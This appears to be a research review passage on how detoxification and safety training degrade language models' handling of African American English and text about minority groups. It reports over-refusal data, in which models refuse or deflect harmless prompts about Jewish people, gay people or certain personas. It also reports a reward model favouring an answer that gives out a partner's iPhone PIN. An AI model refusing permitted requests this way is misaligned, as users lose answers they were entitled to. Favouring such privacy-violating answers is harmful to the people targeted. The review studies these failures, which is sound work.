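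Xu and colleagues used Perspective to filter out toxic text from both their AAE and identity-mention tests, so they may have underestimated the damage. Leaving all the tweets in could overestimate it, because some of the tweets that Perspective flags really are toxic, and a detoxified model should predict those less well. Welbl and colleagues describe no toxicity filter for their tweets. If tweets behaved like C4 documents, loss would rise by 0.90 on those with a score above 0.5 and by 0.17 on the rest. Loss would then rise by 0.09 more for AAE than for WAE just because Perspective flags a larger share of AAE tweets. Part of that 0.09 would come from tweets that are toxic, and part would be harm to tweets that Perspective had misjudged.

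A newer classifier doesn't solve the problem. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested four training-data filters and three guardrails (models that screen prompts and outputs) on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the guardrail Qwen3Guard marked 68.3 percent of those mentioning transgender people as unsafe or controversial, compared with 43.6 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text could be quite different.

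It is safer to have people who know the dialect or belong to the group decide which texts are toxic. An evaluator who can't do this can report loss gaps separately for flagged and unflagged texts. A large difference between dialects among the unflagged texts is strong evidence of harm, but a small difference doesn't rule out harm.

Dialect labels are another source of error. A statistical model assigned the labels in TwitterAAE by inferring demographics, partly from location data, and Welbl and colleagues kept tweets for which the inferred probability was above 0.8. Mislabeled tweets make the dialects look more alike. If the true loss gaps are 0.6 for AAE and 0.3 for WAE, and 15 percent of the tweets labeled AAE are actually WAE, the measured gap for AAE falls to 0.56. But a high cutoff also favors tweets with many distinctive features, and detoxification may raise the loss more on these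 tweets than on the everyday writing of most AAE speakers.

Tokenizers can distort the comparison even when the labels are right. They split common spellings into few tokens and rare ones into many, and loss per token depends on that split. Suppose a tokenizer treats "disrespecting" as one token but splits "disrespectin" into two. Detoxification raises the loss on "disrespecting" from 6.0 to 6.6 and the total loss on "disrespectin" from 8.0 to 9.0. The increase per token is 0.6 for the standard spelling and 0.5 for the AAE one, so detoxification seems to have harmed performance on AAE less. But the increase per word is 0.6 for the standard spelling and 1.0 for the AAE one. With paired texts, evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing the total loss on each sentence or dividing it by the number of words.

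*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* introduces REAL-AAE, which gives evaluators more paired text. It contains 17,479 AAE tweets with standard English versions written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the examples, and in 91.3 percent of cases all three agreed on whether the meaning had been preserved. Because a language model wrote the standard English half, that half may be unusually easy for other models to predict, which is a drawback for a loss test. The tweets' AAE labels also come from TwitterAAE, so it is still uncertain who wrote them.

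### Detoxification across languages

Losses can also be larger for speakers of some languages than others. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four multilingual models on 300 non-toxic sentences in one language and tested them in seven. The table shows perplexity on 100 non-toxic test sentences per language, averaged over the test languages.

| Language used for detoxification | Aya-expanse-8B | Aya-23-8B | mT5-Large | BLOOM-7B1 |
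|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 26 | 70 | 78 |
| Arabic | 30 | 24 | 110 | 10 |
| Chinese | 33 | 28 | 86 | 4 |
| English | 41 | 37 | 105 | 6 |
| German | 24 | 28 | 112 | 28 |
| Hindi | 35 | 28 | 110 | 8 |
| Russian | 35 | 29 | 96 | 116 |
| Spanish | 123 | 60 | 97 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on Spanish multiplied Aya-expanse's average perplexity by 3.5, and every version of mT5-Large got worse, but BLOOM's perplexity fell in all cases except Russian. It is hard to believe that 300 Chinese sentences made BLOOM twenty times better at predicting text in seven languages. Beniwal and colleagues describe the measure only as perplexity on non-toxic samples, which could mean the human-written sentences or the models' continuations. If it means the continuations, repetition might explain a very low value.

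A large drop in toxicity didn't always come with higher perplexity. When Aya-expanse completed toxic sentences, fine-tuning on Spanish reduced the average toxicity score from 0.23 to 0.13, and fine-tuning on German reduced it to 0.14. Perplexity rose sharply after fine-tuning on Spanish but fell after fine-tuning on German.

The German result also shows how an average can hide which languages do worse. Perplexity fell by about 55 points in two test languages and by 9 in another, but it rose in the remaining four. Because Beniwal and colleagues subtracted perplexities and averaged the differences, the two languages with the highest starting values dominate the average. Converting each language's figures to a loss gap before averaging would have prevented this. One column in their tables is labeled Amharic, which isn't among the seven languages they list, so readers can't be sure which results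 belong to which language.

### Evidence from newer models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the central test on a current model, comparing loss by dialect or group before and after detoxification. Recent detoxification papers typically report a single figure for fluency. *UniDetox* (2025), for example, reports toxicity, the external perplexity of the output, diversity and accuracy on general-knowledge questions in its main results, but not loss by group. The 2021 numbers therefore don't show how large the loss gaps would be today.

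Research on newer models shows that they are still weaker in African American English (AAE). *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* splits sentences in two and measures how well six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, predict the second half in each dialect. All six preferred the standard English continuation even when the first half was in AAE. The models had already been instruction-tuned, and the paper doesn't compare them with versions from before that tuning, so the preference could come from the original training data, the later tuning or both.

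Training data filters still remove text about minorities. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but left vulnerable groups even more underrepresented in the data. This underrepresentation is the first step in the process that Welbl and colleagues observed, but Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't measure the second step, its effect on a model's loss.

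*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compares the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B with an "uncensored" version that lacks its safeguards. On prompts in African American English (AAE), removing the safeguards lowered accuracy by about 1 percent and raised the reading-ease score of the answers by 11 percent. The paper suggests that safeguards may restrain a model's tendency to simplify its answers for AAE speakers. The drop in accuracy is also some evidence that safety training did not badly damage the model's grasp of AAE, since removing the safeguards might otherwise have improved accuracy. But accuracy on reasoning problems is a coarse measure, and a model can answer an AAE question correctly while predicting AAE text poorly.

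The closest recent equivalent to the before-and-after test, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), compares languages and measures helpfulness instead of loss. The researchers gave harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones to safety-trained models and to versions of those models with the tendency to refuse removed. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, compared each pair of answers. The paper measures the harm from safety training as the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the modified version. For Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, this share was higher in the other languages tested than in English.

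Yoon and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment and found the reverse. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The judge preferred the copy without safety training in 57.9 percent of comparisons in English, but in an average of only 41.6 percent in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The released Qwen3-32B showed a similar pattern. A likely reason is that the English safety examples had less influence on how the model answered in other languages.

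This result makes the effect on AAE hard to predict. Safety training in standard English might affect AAE less than WAE, as it did with other languages, or more, if the training examples treat features of AAE as signs of toxicity. Yoon and colleagues leave AAE to future work, but running their two copies of Qwen3 on paired AAE and WAE tweets would measure the loss gap for each dialect without further training.

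## Measuring topic coverage in what the model writes

A detoxified model can have a small loss gap on text about a group and still almost never write about that group. Welbl and colleagues proved this for output filtering. They advise evaluators to treat a large loss gap as evidence of bias, but never to conclude from a small gap that a model is unbiased.

### Why a small loss gap proves little

The proof concerns a system that draws a complete text from a language model and scores it with a toxicity classifier. The system accepts the text if it scores below a threshold. It accepts any other text only with a small probability, ε, and otherwise draws again. (The algorithm printed in the paper has the inequality reversed, so it would keep the toxic texts and reject the rest.) Filtering doesn't change the model's own held-out perplexity, but the model and filter together also assign every text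 a probability, so the whole system has its own loss.

Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most −(ln ε)/n (their Observation 1).

1. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes the text x, and c(x) the probability that the filter accepts it, which is either 1 or ε. A single draw then produces x and passes the filter with probability p(x)c(x).
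2. The system draws until it accepts something, so the probability that it finally returns x is q(x) = p(x)c(x)/Z, where Z is the share of all draws that pass.
3. Z is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller, so q(x) ≥ p(x)c(x).
4. c(x) is at least ε, so q(x) ≥ εp(x).
5. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and dividing by n shows that the new loss is at most the old loss plus −(ln ε)/n.

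Suppose the classifier wrongly flags every text about women, and ε is 10⁻⁸. The negative logarithm of ε is 18.4, so on texts of 100 tokens the loss rises by at most 0.18 and the perplexity by at most 20 percent. Yet if a tenth of the original model's texts were about women, only about one in 900 million texts would be about women after filtering.

The change is hard to see in the loss because the filter penalizes a text once, while the loss averages that penalty over all the text's tokens. The penalty can raise the loss by at most 0.018 per token on a 1,000-token text, but by up to 0.92 on a 20-token text, enough to multiply perplexity by 2.5. The change would therefore be easier to see on short test texts, but its cause would still be unclear. A model that predicts every word slightly less well but writes about women as often as before can have the same loss gap as one that avoids writing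 about them.

Welbl and colleagues calculated upper limits on the loss gaps for BOLD, the Wikipedia sentences they also used to test training filters. For a filter that returns the least toxic of four samples, the limits ranged from 0.09 for sentences about Asian Americans to 0.13 for those about female actors. Even a smaller gap can mean that a text appears far less often. If a text has a higher toxicity score than 90 percent of what the model writes for a given prompt, the filter returns it only when the other three samples all score even higher. This makes the text 250 times rarer (4 × 0.1³ = 0.004), but adds only 0.055 to the loss if the text is 100 tokens long.

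The researchers also tested the threshold filter from the proof, with ε set to 10⁻⁸. At a threshold of 0.05, the limits were 0.05 for African Americans and 0.03 for European Americans. If sentences average 30 tokens, each flagged sentence adds 0.61. These limits would then mean the filter almost completely blocks about 8 percent of sentences about African Americans and 5 percent of those about European Americans. The percentages are rough because the limits are rounded, but they are easier to judge than the loss gaps.

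The same doubt applies to training-data filters. If a model reproduced its training data perfectly, filtering its output would be equivalent to filtering that data. A new model that perfectly learned what remained would therefore have the same small loss gap and the same missing subjects. Real training isn't perfect, and Welbl and colleagues don't claim that the limit of −(ln ε)/n carries over exactly.

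### Counting mentions and judging their tone

The most direct test of topic coverage is to generate text with the original and detoxified models and count the outputs that mention each group. A group's mention rate is the share of outputs that refer to it, and its mention ratio is the detoxified model's rate divided by the original's. Both models need the same prompts, most of which shouldn't name any group, because a prompt about a gay couple almost guarantees a mention.

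More mentions of a group are not an improvement if they are hostile, so evaluators should also report their tone. The counts below are invented and assume 10,000 outputs per model.

| | Original | Detoxified model A | Detoxified model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that mention gay people | 70 | 30 | 90 |
| Hostile mentions | 20 | 2 | 60 |
| Neutral or friendly mentions | 50 | 28 | 30 |
| Mention ratio | – | 0.43 | 1.29 |
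| Ratio for neutral or friendly mentions | – | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Model B writes fewer neutral or friendly texts about gay people than the original did, even though its mention ratio alone suggests better coverage. Model A has lost most of the hostile mentions, but also nearly half of the harmless ones. Counting mentions of a majority group would show whether model A writes less about people in general.

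Mentions are rare, so the test needs many outputs. The drop from 50 to 28 is about 2.5 times its standard error. With 1,000 outputs per model, the counts would be about 5 and 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People, preferably members of the group, should judge the tone, since a toxicity classifier may flag harmless mentions and miss contempt in polite language.

A word's share of a model's toxic outputs can rise even if the model uses the word less often. In the experiments by Welbl and colleagues, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7 percent of the unfiltered model's outputs and in 4.1 percent of its outputs with a toxicity score above 0.5. For the model with the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2 percent of the outputs that scored above 0.5. If, to use invented rates, 4 percent of the unfiltered model's outputs and 0.4 percent of the filtered model's scored above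 0.5, high-scoring outputs with the word "gay" would have fallen from 0.16 to 0.12 percent of all outputs. Measuring coverage requires the word's frequency across all of the filtered model's outputs, which Welbl and colleagues don't report.

Evaluators usually find mentions with a word list, which also needs checking. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, collected identity terms from Wikipedia and removed ambiguous ones such as "black". Their labels agreed with human labels on 93 to 99.8 percent of online comments, depending on the group. Agreement was highest for straight people, but only about 0.3 percent of the comments concerned them, so a program that never applied the label would have been right 99.7 percent of the time. More useful measures are the share of real mentions that the list finds and the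 share of its finds that are real.

Comparing a detoxified model with the original also can't show whether the original covered a group well. Proebsting and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which four systems wrote love stories, and essentially all the couples were straight. A detoxified version of such a system could have a mention ratio of 1 for gay couples and still hardly ever write about them.

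### Topicality and range of subjects

Mention rates show what a model writes about unprompted. To test whether it can handle a subject that a user raises, an evaluator can measure topicality by group, which is the share of continuations that stay on topic when the prompt is about that group. The prompts should come in matched pairs, such as "The two husbands opened a bakery because" and "The husband and wife opened a bakery because", and raters shouldn't know which model wrote each continuation.

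Suppose detoxification lowers topicality from 90 to 84 percent on prompts about straight couples and from 88 to 61 percent on prompts about gay couples. The drops are 6 and 27 points, so the loss is 21 points larger on the prompts about gay couples. Xu and colleagues used crowdworkers to make a similar comparison for dialect, and topicality fell more on AAE prompts. Automatic scoring by embedding similarity is cheaper, but it gives high scores to continuations that merely repeat the prompt.

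A model's outputs can mention a group often, politely and on topic, yet cover only one subject. To measure the range of subjects, an evaluator collects the outputs that mention the group and sorts them by subject, either with a topic classifier or by clustering their embeddings. The entropy of the subjects' shares of these outputs measures the spread, and e raised to the entropy gives the effective number of subjects.

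For example, suppose the original model's texts about Muslims divide into family life (40 percent), politics (30), work (20) and sport (10). The entropy is 1.28, equivalent to an effective number of 3.6 equally common subjects. After detoxification, 85 percent of the texts are general appeals for tolerance, which are classed as politics, and the other three subjects have 5 percent each. The entropy falls to 0.59 and the effective number of subjects to 1.8. Both models' outputs must be sorted with the same classifier or set of clusters. The samples must also be the same size, because a smaller one will miss rare subjects. Entropy barely changes when a subject with a 1 percent share disappears, so the results should include the shares themselves.

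### Refusals and deflections in chat models

A chat model's bland, safe answer is often a refusal such as "I can't help with that", which has a very low toxicity score whatever the question was. The model can also deflect, which means avoiding the question without openly declining, for example by offering a general statement about respect. The refusal or deflection rate for a group is the share of harmless prompts about that group that get either kind of reply.

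Loss tests can miss refusals for the same reason they miss output filters. If safety training makes a model refuse 999 of every 1,000 questions about a group but doesn't change the remaining answers, the average loss per token on 100-token human-written answers rises by only ln(1000)/100, or about 0.07.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, 25 of each of ten types, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One type asks about absurd discrimination against real groups ("Why can gay people not time-travel?"). Another asks about real forms of discrimination against things that aren't people ("Why should white grapes not have kids?"). The team read every reply and labeled it a partial refusal if it both refused and answered.

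| Model (2023) | Real groups: full + partial refusals | Nonsense groups: full + partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 16% + 24% | 60% + 16% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 4% + 32% | 28% + 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% + 0% | 8% + 4% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail prompt | 24% + 16% | 24% + 12% |
| GPT-4 | 0% + 0% | 0% + 8% |

With one added guardrail instruction, Mistral refused 40 percent of the questions about real groups, up from none. Llama 2 refused questions about grapes more often than questions about real groups, which suggests that it reacted to words associated with discrimination at least as much as to the names of groups. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. However, 25 prompts per type are too few to compare one group with another, and a model that refuses 11 percent of such prompts would still have about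 a one in twenty chance of answering all 25.

*OR-Bench* (2024) is a much larger test, with about 80,000 automatically generated harmless prompts. It defines over-refusal as declining when a safe and plausible answer is possible. Its prompts are sorted by the harm they resemble, such as violence or hate, so it doesn't give refusal rates by group either.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audits 21 open models and is the broadest source of refusal rates by group. It tests them on prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest, BOLD and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 groups. Two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also labeled every reply, including their own, as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6 percent of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3 percent of those about Jewish people and 11.5 percent of those about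 Latinos. When a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B refused to respond, saying that a reply might seem discriminatory.

On BOLD, the same Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.5 percent of prompts. Nine models refused at most 0.12 percent, so their refusal rates could hardly differ between groups. BOLD prompts are openings of Wikipedia sentences, while ToxiGen consists of assertions about groups, half of them hateful. Any hateful statement mislabeled as harmless would also raise the ToxiGen rates. The finding that some models refuse harmless text about Jewish people more often therefore seems to hold for provocative or unusual prompts, but it can't be extended to encyclopedic ones.

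The two judges' refusal counts in the audit are almost perfectly correlated (0.99), but the human check of the judges is unreliable. Al Hasan and Biswas report that one of them reviewed 50 XSTest replies on which the judges disagreed, and sided with one judge 47 times and the other 41 times. Those counts total more than 50, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels, and an appendix reports perfect agreement on XSTest. The judges are also told to count any benign reply as a safe answer, so the audit would miss a bland reply that isn't evasive enough to pass for a refusal.

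An evaluator has to keep harmful prompts out of this comparison. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models refuse toxic requests about some groups but comply with the same requests about others, for instance declining to list stereotypes about Mexicans but listing some about the French. A higher refusal rate means better protection for a group when the prompts are toxic but worse service when they are harmless. If one group's test set contains more hateful prompts, its overall refusal rate will rise for that reason alone. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for this by recalculating each group's rate with the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts. For Llama-3-8B on ToxiGen, the correction was at most 1.2 percentage points.

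### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Models may also respond differently to the same request depending on the identity in the prompt. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, gave Llama 2 models non-toxic prompts and found that safety reduced helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others.

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured how often 16 open models refuse harmless tasks when told to adopt a persona. They told each model to adopt one of 15 personas, such as a Black person or a Christian, and then to do one of three tasks, with nine wordings of the instructions. Models refused to rate how offensive a text is in 14.7 percent of cases on average, to rate politeness in 5.6 percent, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another in 1.4 percent.

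Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7 percent for the Black persona, 12.3 percent for the white, 8.3 percent for the Muslim and 5.6 percent for the Christian. The high rate for white personas suggests that mentioning race at all caused many of the refusals. Refusal rates varied far more between models than between personas. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87 percent of the time, Llama3.1-8B 6 percent and Qwen2.5-32B never. But newer models didn't always refuse less often. Gemma2-9B refused 13.2 percent of the time, almost entirely because of the personas, while the older Gemma-7B refused 0.2 percent.

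Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas, and their results support this for the newer Llama and Qwen models. But they detected refusals by looking for opening phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so a model that has learned to deflect politely without those phrases would appear to have stopped refusing.

A sensitive task can still produce large differences in a model that did fairly well in that study. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B answered a questionnaire on abortion stigma in the role of 627 invented people. It refused for about 9 percent of them overall. The refusal rate was 42.6 percent for very religious personas and 7.8 percent for somewhat religious ones. It was 8.1 percent for white personas and 75 percent for those whose race was "Other". The "Other" group must have been small, given the overall rate,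 and the model cited the persona's age in some refusals, so race may not explain the whole difference.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, separated the effect of a user's stated identity from that of their dialect. They gave 2,219 BOLD prompts to Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Some versions began with a statement that the user was Black, white or Singaporean, and others put the instruction in African-American or Singaporean English. Stating a Black identity raised the refusal rate, while using either dialect lowered it to near zero but led to more negative content. Comparing refusal rates alone would have missed that increase. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, not native speakers, so the result may not hold for how people actually write.

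Refusal rates can differ between groups in surprising directions. *VISTA* (2026), a test of models that interpret images, sorts refusals into empty replies, explicit refusals and disclaimers that avoid the question, such as a remark that one shouldn't judge by appearance. It found that four of six models refused at most 2.2 percent of requests about people of any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 percent of requests about Asian people, 36.6 percent about white people and 35.4 percent about Black people. Most of its refusals were disclaimers, which a search for "I cannot" would largely have missed.

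### Moderation systems around the model

Many services also pass a chat model's replies through a separate moderation system, which can block text about a group even if the model writes it. Proebsting and colleagues measure this with a suppression ratio. Using only texts that a system should allow, they find the share it flags of the texts about a given group and divide by the share it flags overall. If a system flags 10 percent of harmless texts about disabled people and 4 percent of all harmless texts, the ratio is 2.5. For systems that return only scores, they divide median scores instead.

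They tested five systems on about 544,000 online comments and posts, and on about 24,000 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. The table shows the group with the highest ratio in each case.

| System | Comments and posts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
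| Llama Guard (flags) | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Anthropic (flags) | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

Suppression also affected dominant groups. In comments and posts, text about the marginalized group in each pair was generally suppressed more than text about the dominant one, except for race, but the longer texts showed no clear pattern. The high ratios for men probably reflect plots more than identity. When Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of the longer texts that OpenAI's system had wrongly flagged, 29 involved violence, and summaries about men may contain more shootings. OpenAI's system wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the longer texts, so a ratio of 5.05 for men means that it wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the longer texts about them.

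Perspective came closest to equal treatment in this table, but not on every data set. In one data set, the comments are the same short phrases with different identity words inserted, which removes most differences in content. On those phrases, Perspective's ratio for LGBT terms was 3.6. OpenAI's system had ratios of 3.59 for LGBT terms, 1.83 for terms for straight people, and close to 0 for every other group.

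Results for one system don't carry over to another. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compares seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, and the same sentence often received markedly different ratings, especially for certain groups. An evaluator should therefore test the complete service. If a model refuses 3 percent of harmless requests about a group and the moderation system blocks 5 percent of the remaining answers, users get no answer to about 7.9 percent of those requests. Testing either component alone would miss this combined rate.

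## Why the damage falls more on minority language, and what reduces it

Detoxification raises a model's loss more on AAE and on text with identity mentions than on WAE. Xu and colleagues trace this difference to the labeled data that every method uses to tell toxic from harmless text. They argue that the data link AAE and identity mentions with toxicity, that classifiers learn this link, and that detoxification passes it on to the language model.

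### How the link gets into the data

Part of the link comes from annotators who don't know AAE and misjudge it as toxic. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, estimated the dialect of tweets in two widely used training sets for classifiers. The probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in one set (r = 0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the other (r = 0.35). These correlations don't prove that the annotators were wrong. The first set's creators started their search from a list of hate-speech terms, so their AAE tweets may contain more slurs than AAE tweets in general.

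To isolate the annotators' role, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and five ratings per tweet in each condition. One group of crowdworkers saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Crowdworkers who saw only the text judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5 percent of their ratings. The share fell to 33.1 percent in the dialect group and 30.1 percent in the race group. The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so some of the judgments must have depended on what the crowdworkers knew about the author.

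The link can also arise when every label is right, because people often name a minority group in order to attack it. Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both cite a 2018 paper by Lucas Dixon and colleagues on this point. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 30 of the toxic comments and 45 of the harmless ones. Then 40 percent of the comments with "gay" are toxic, compared with 10 percent of all comments, and a classifier that relies on single words will give a higher toxicity score to any text that contains "gay". Better annotators couldn't fix this, since the labels are already right, but adding 225 harmless comments with the word would, by lowering the toxic share of comments that contain it to 10 percent.

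Classifiers learn these associations. Sap and colleagues trained one on the first set of tweets, and it wrongly labeled 46.3 percent of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of the inoffensive WAE tweets. Annotators had judged all of these tweets inoffensive, so the classifier's errors went beyond theirs. Perspective made similar mistakes. It gave the AAE sentence "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95, and its standard English equivalent, "I saw him yesterday", a score of 0.06.

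### Where each method picks it up

The labels enter each detoxification method at a different point. Xu and colleagues describe how they enter DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering. The other rows of the table are inferences from how the methods work.

| Method | Where the labels enter | Effect on harmless minority text |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT | Choice of non-toxic comments for further training | The comments contain little of it, so the model partly forgets it |
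| Training-data filter | Toxicity scores of documents | The model sees less of it during training |
| PPLM | Classifier that reads the hidden states | Each update shifts the states away from it |
| GeDi | Training data of the smaller model | Its words become less probable |
| DExperts | Training data of the expert and anti-expert | The anti-expert favors its words, so the formula suppresses them |
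| Output filtering | Classifier that ranks the samples | The system returns a different sample |
| Activation edits | Texts that define the toxic direction | The direction includes traces of dialect or subject |
| Preference tuning | Comparisons by people or a reward model | Answers that contain it lose more often |

Xu and colleagues tested several methods to show that the problem lies in biased data and not in any one technique. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they trained all the methods on the same comments and never replaced the labels with better ones.

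### False positives after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues found signs of both associations in Perspective. AAE tweets scored 0.36 on average, compared with 0.26 for WAE tweets, although some of that difference could be due to the tweets' content. The strictest training filter also raised the share of high-scoring outputs containing "gay" from 4.1 to 30.2 percent, and the share containing "muslim" from 3.9 to 11.7 percent.

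As a rough check, one member of the team read 50 random continuations and judged 34 percent toxic, 32 percent false positives and 34 percent unclear.

The evidence of error is stronger for outputs that scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, most of these were false positives according to human ratings, whatever their subject. The samples were small, and the system that combined all three methods produced only three such outputs for annotators to rate. But any imperfect classifier would tend to produce this result once toxic text becomes rare. Suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of toxic outputs and 1 percent of harmless ones. If 400 of 10,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 320 of them and 96 harmless ones, so 23 percent of the flagged outputs are false positives. If detoxification leaves only 20 toxic outputs, it flags 16 of them and about 100 harmless ones, and the share rises to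 86 percent.

At that point, a developer who keeps pushing the toxicity score down will mostly be removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether further reductions would make outputs less toxic to human readers or only worsen the side effects. The low thresholds of their training filters may add to the problem. They were far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that is sensible for moderating comments, and the team warns that Perspective's bias corrections, which Jigsaw optimized for higher scores, may not work as well at such low settings.

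Automatic scores can also exaggerate how differently a model treats two dialects. Welbl and colleagues used AAE and WAE tweets as prompts and had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. The human ratings below are averages on a scale from 0 (non-toxic) to 1 (toxic).

| Model | Measure | AAE prompts | WAE prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Toxicity probability | 0.72 | 0.59 |
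| Unfiltered | Human rating | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strictest training filter | Toxicity probability | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Strictest training filter | Human rating | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Toxicity probability was clearly higher for AAE prompts with both models, while human ratings were similar across dialects. The similarity is more notable because the annotators had no information about dialect, so any bias against AAE should have raised their ratings of AAE continuations. But the human ratings had standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, and for the unfiltered model the true difference between the dialects could be almost 0.1 in either direction. The ratings therefore don't confirm the automatic result, but they can't rule it out.

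### Rival explanations

Xu and colleagues trained on comments but tested on tweets. This mismatch could cause some of the damage even without biased labels, especially if AAE tweets resemble the comments less than the WAE versions do. But Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they filtered web documents instead of training on comments, and they also found it on Wikipedia sentences about minorities, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

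Another possible cause is the scarcity of AAE in training data. It accounts for only 0.07 percent of C4's documents, which might make a model's performance on the dialect easier to damage. If filtering had raised every loss by the same percentage, the increase would have been 16 percent larger on AAE than on WAE because the loss on AAE started higher (5.53 against 4.77). But poor initial performance can't explain why the largest increase on the Wikipedia sentences was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model predicted best.

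Researchers could separate these causes with an experiment that starts with two base models, one trained on the usual amount of AAE and one on much more. They would apply DAPT to three copies of each, using equally large sets of comments, differing only in how the comments were chosen. One set would contain comments that ordinary crowdworkers had labeled non-toxic, another would contain comments that AAE speakers had labeled non-toxic, and the third would be a random selection. They would then measure the loss gaps of all six models on paired AAE and WAE sentences, some from tweets and some from comments.

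| Main cause | Expected change in the extra damage to AAE |
|---|---|
| Biased labels | It shrinks when AAE speakers supply the labels |
| Shift from comments to tweets | It appears even with random comments, and shrinks when the test sentences are comments |
| Scarcity of AAE | It shrinks in the base model that saw more AAE, whoever supplied the labels |

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Welbl and colleagues varied the labels in this way. Biased labels are still the best-supported explanation for the damage to text about minorities, and scarcity and style seem to matter less there. For AAE, biased labels, scarcity and style probably all contribute.

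### Blocklists

Similar damage can occur without annotators or classifiers. C4's creators removed every web page that contained a word from a blocklist originally made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that still contained those pages. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of the AAE documents and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of the WAE documents. A model trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, so they may be less reliable for web pages.

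The blocklist removed a lot of text it wasn't meant to catch. When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 removed documents by vocabulary, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, law or politics. Among mentions of identity, words for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. The team read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage. Most of the sample did contain material the blocklist targets, but Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web data.

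The loss gaps in the tests by Welbl and colleagues reflect only the damage that their own filters added. Their "unfiltered" model had learned from C4, whose blocklist had already removed many AAE documents. The blocklist isn't the main reason AAE is so rare in C4, though. Restoring all the removed documents would raise AAE's share from 0.07 percent to only about 0.11 percent.

### Reward models

Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then converted the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) using fixed grammar and spelling rules. All 17 models chose the better answer less often in AAE. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the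 drops were statistically significant.

Such errors can weaken protection against harmful answers as well as coverage of marginalized groups. For a prompt requesting a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was in WAE, but favored an answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was in AAE.

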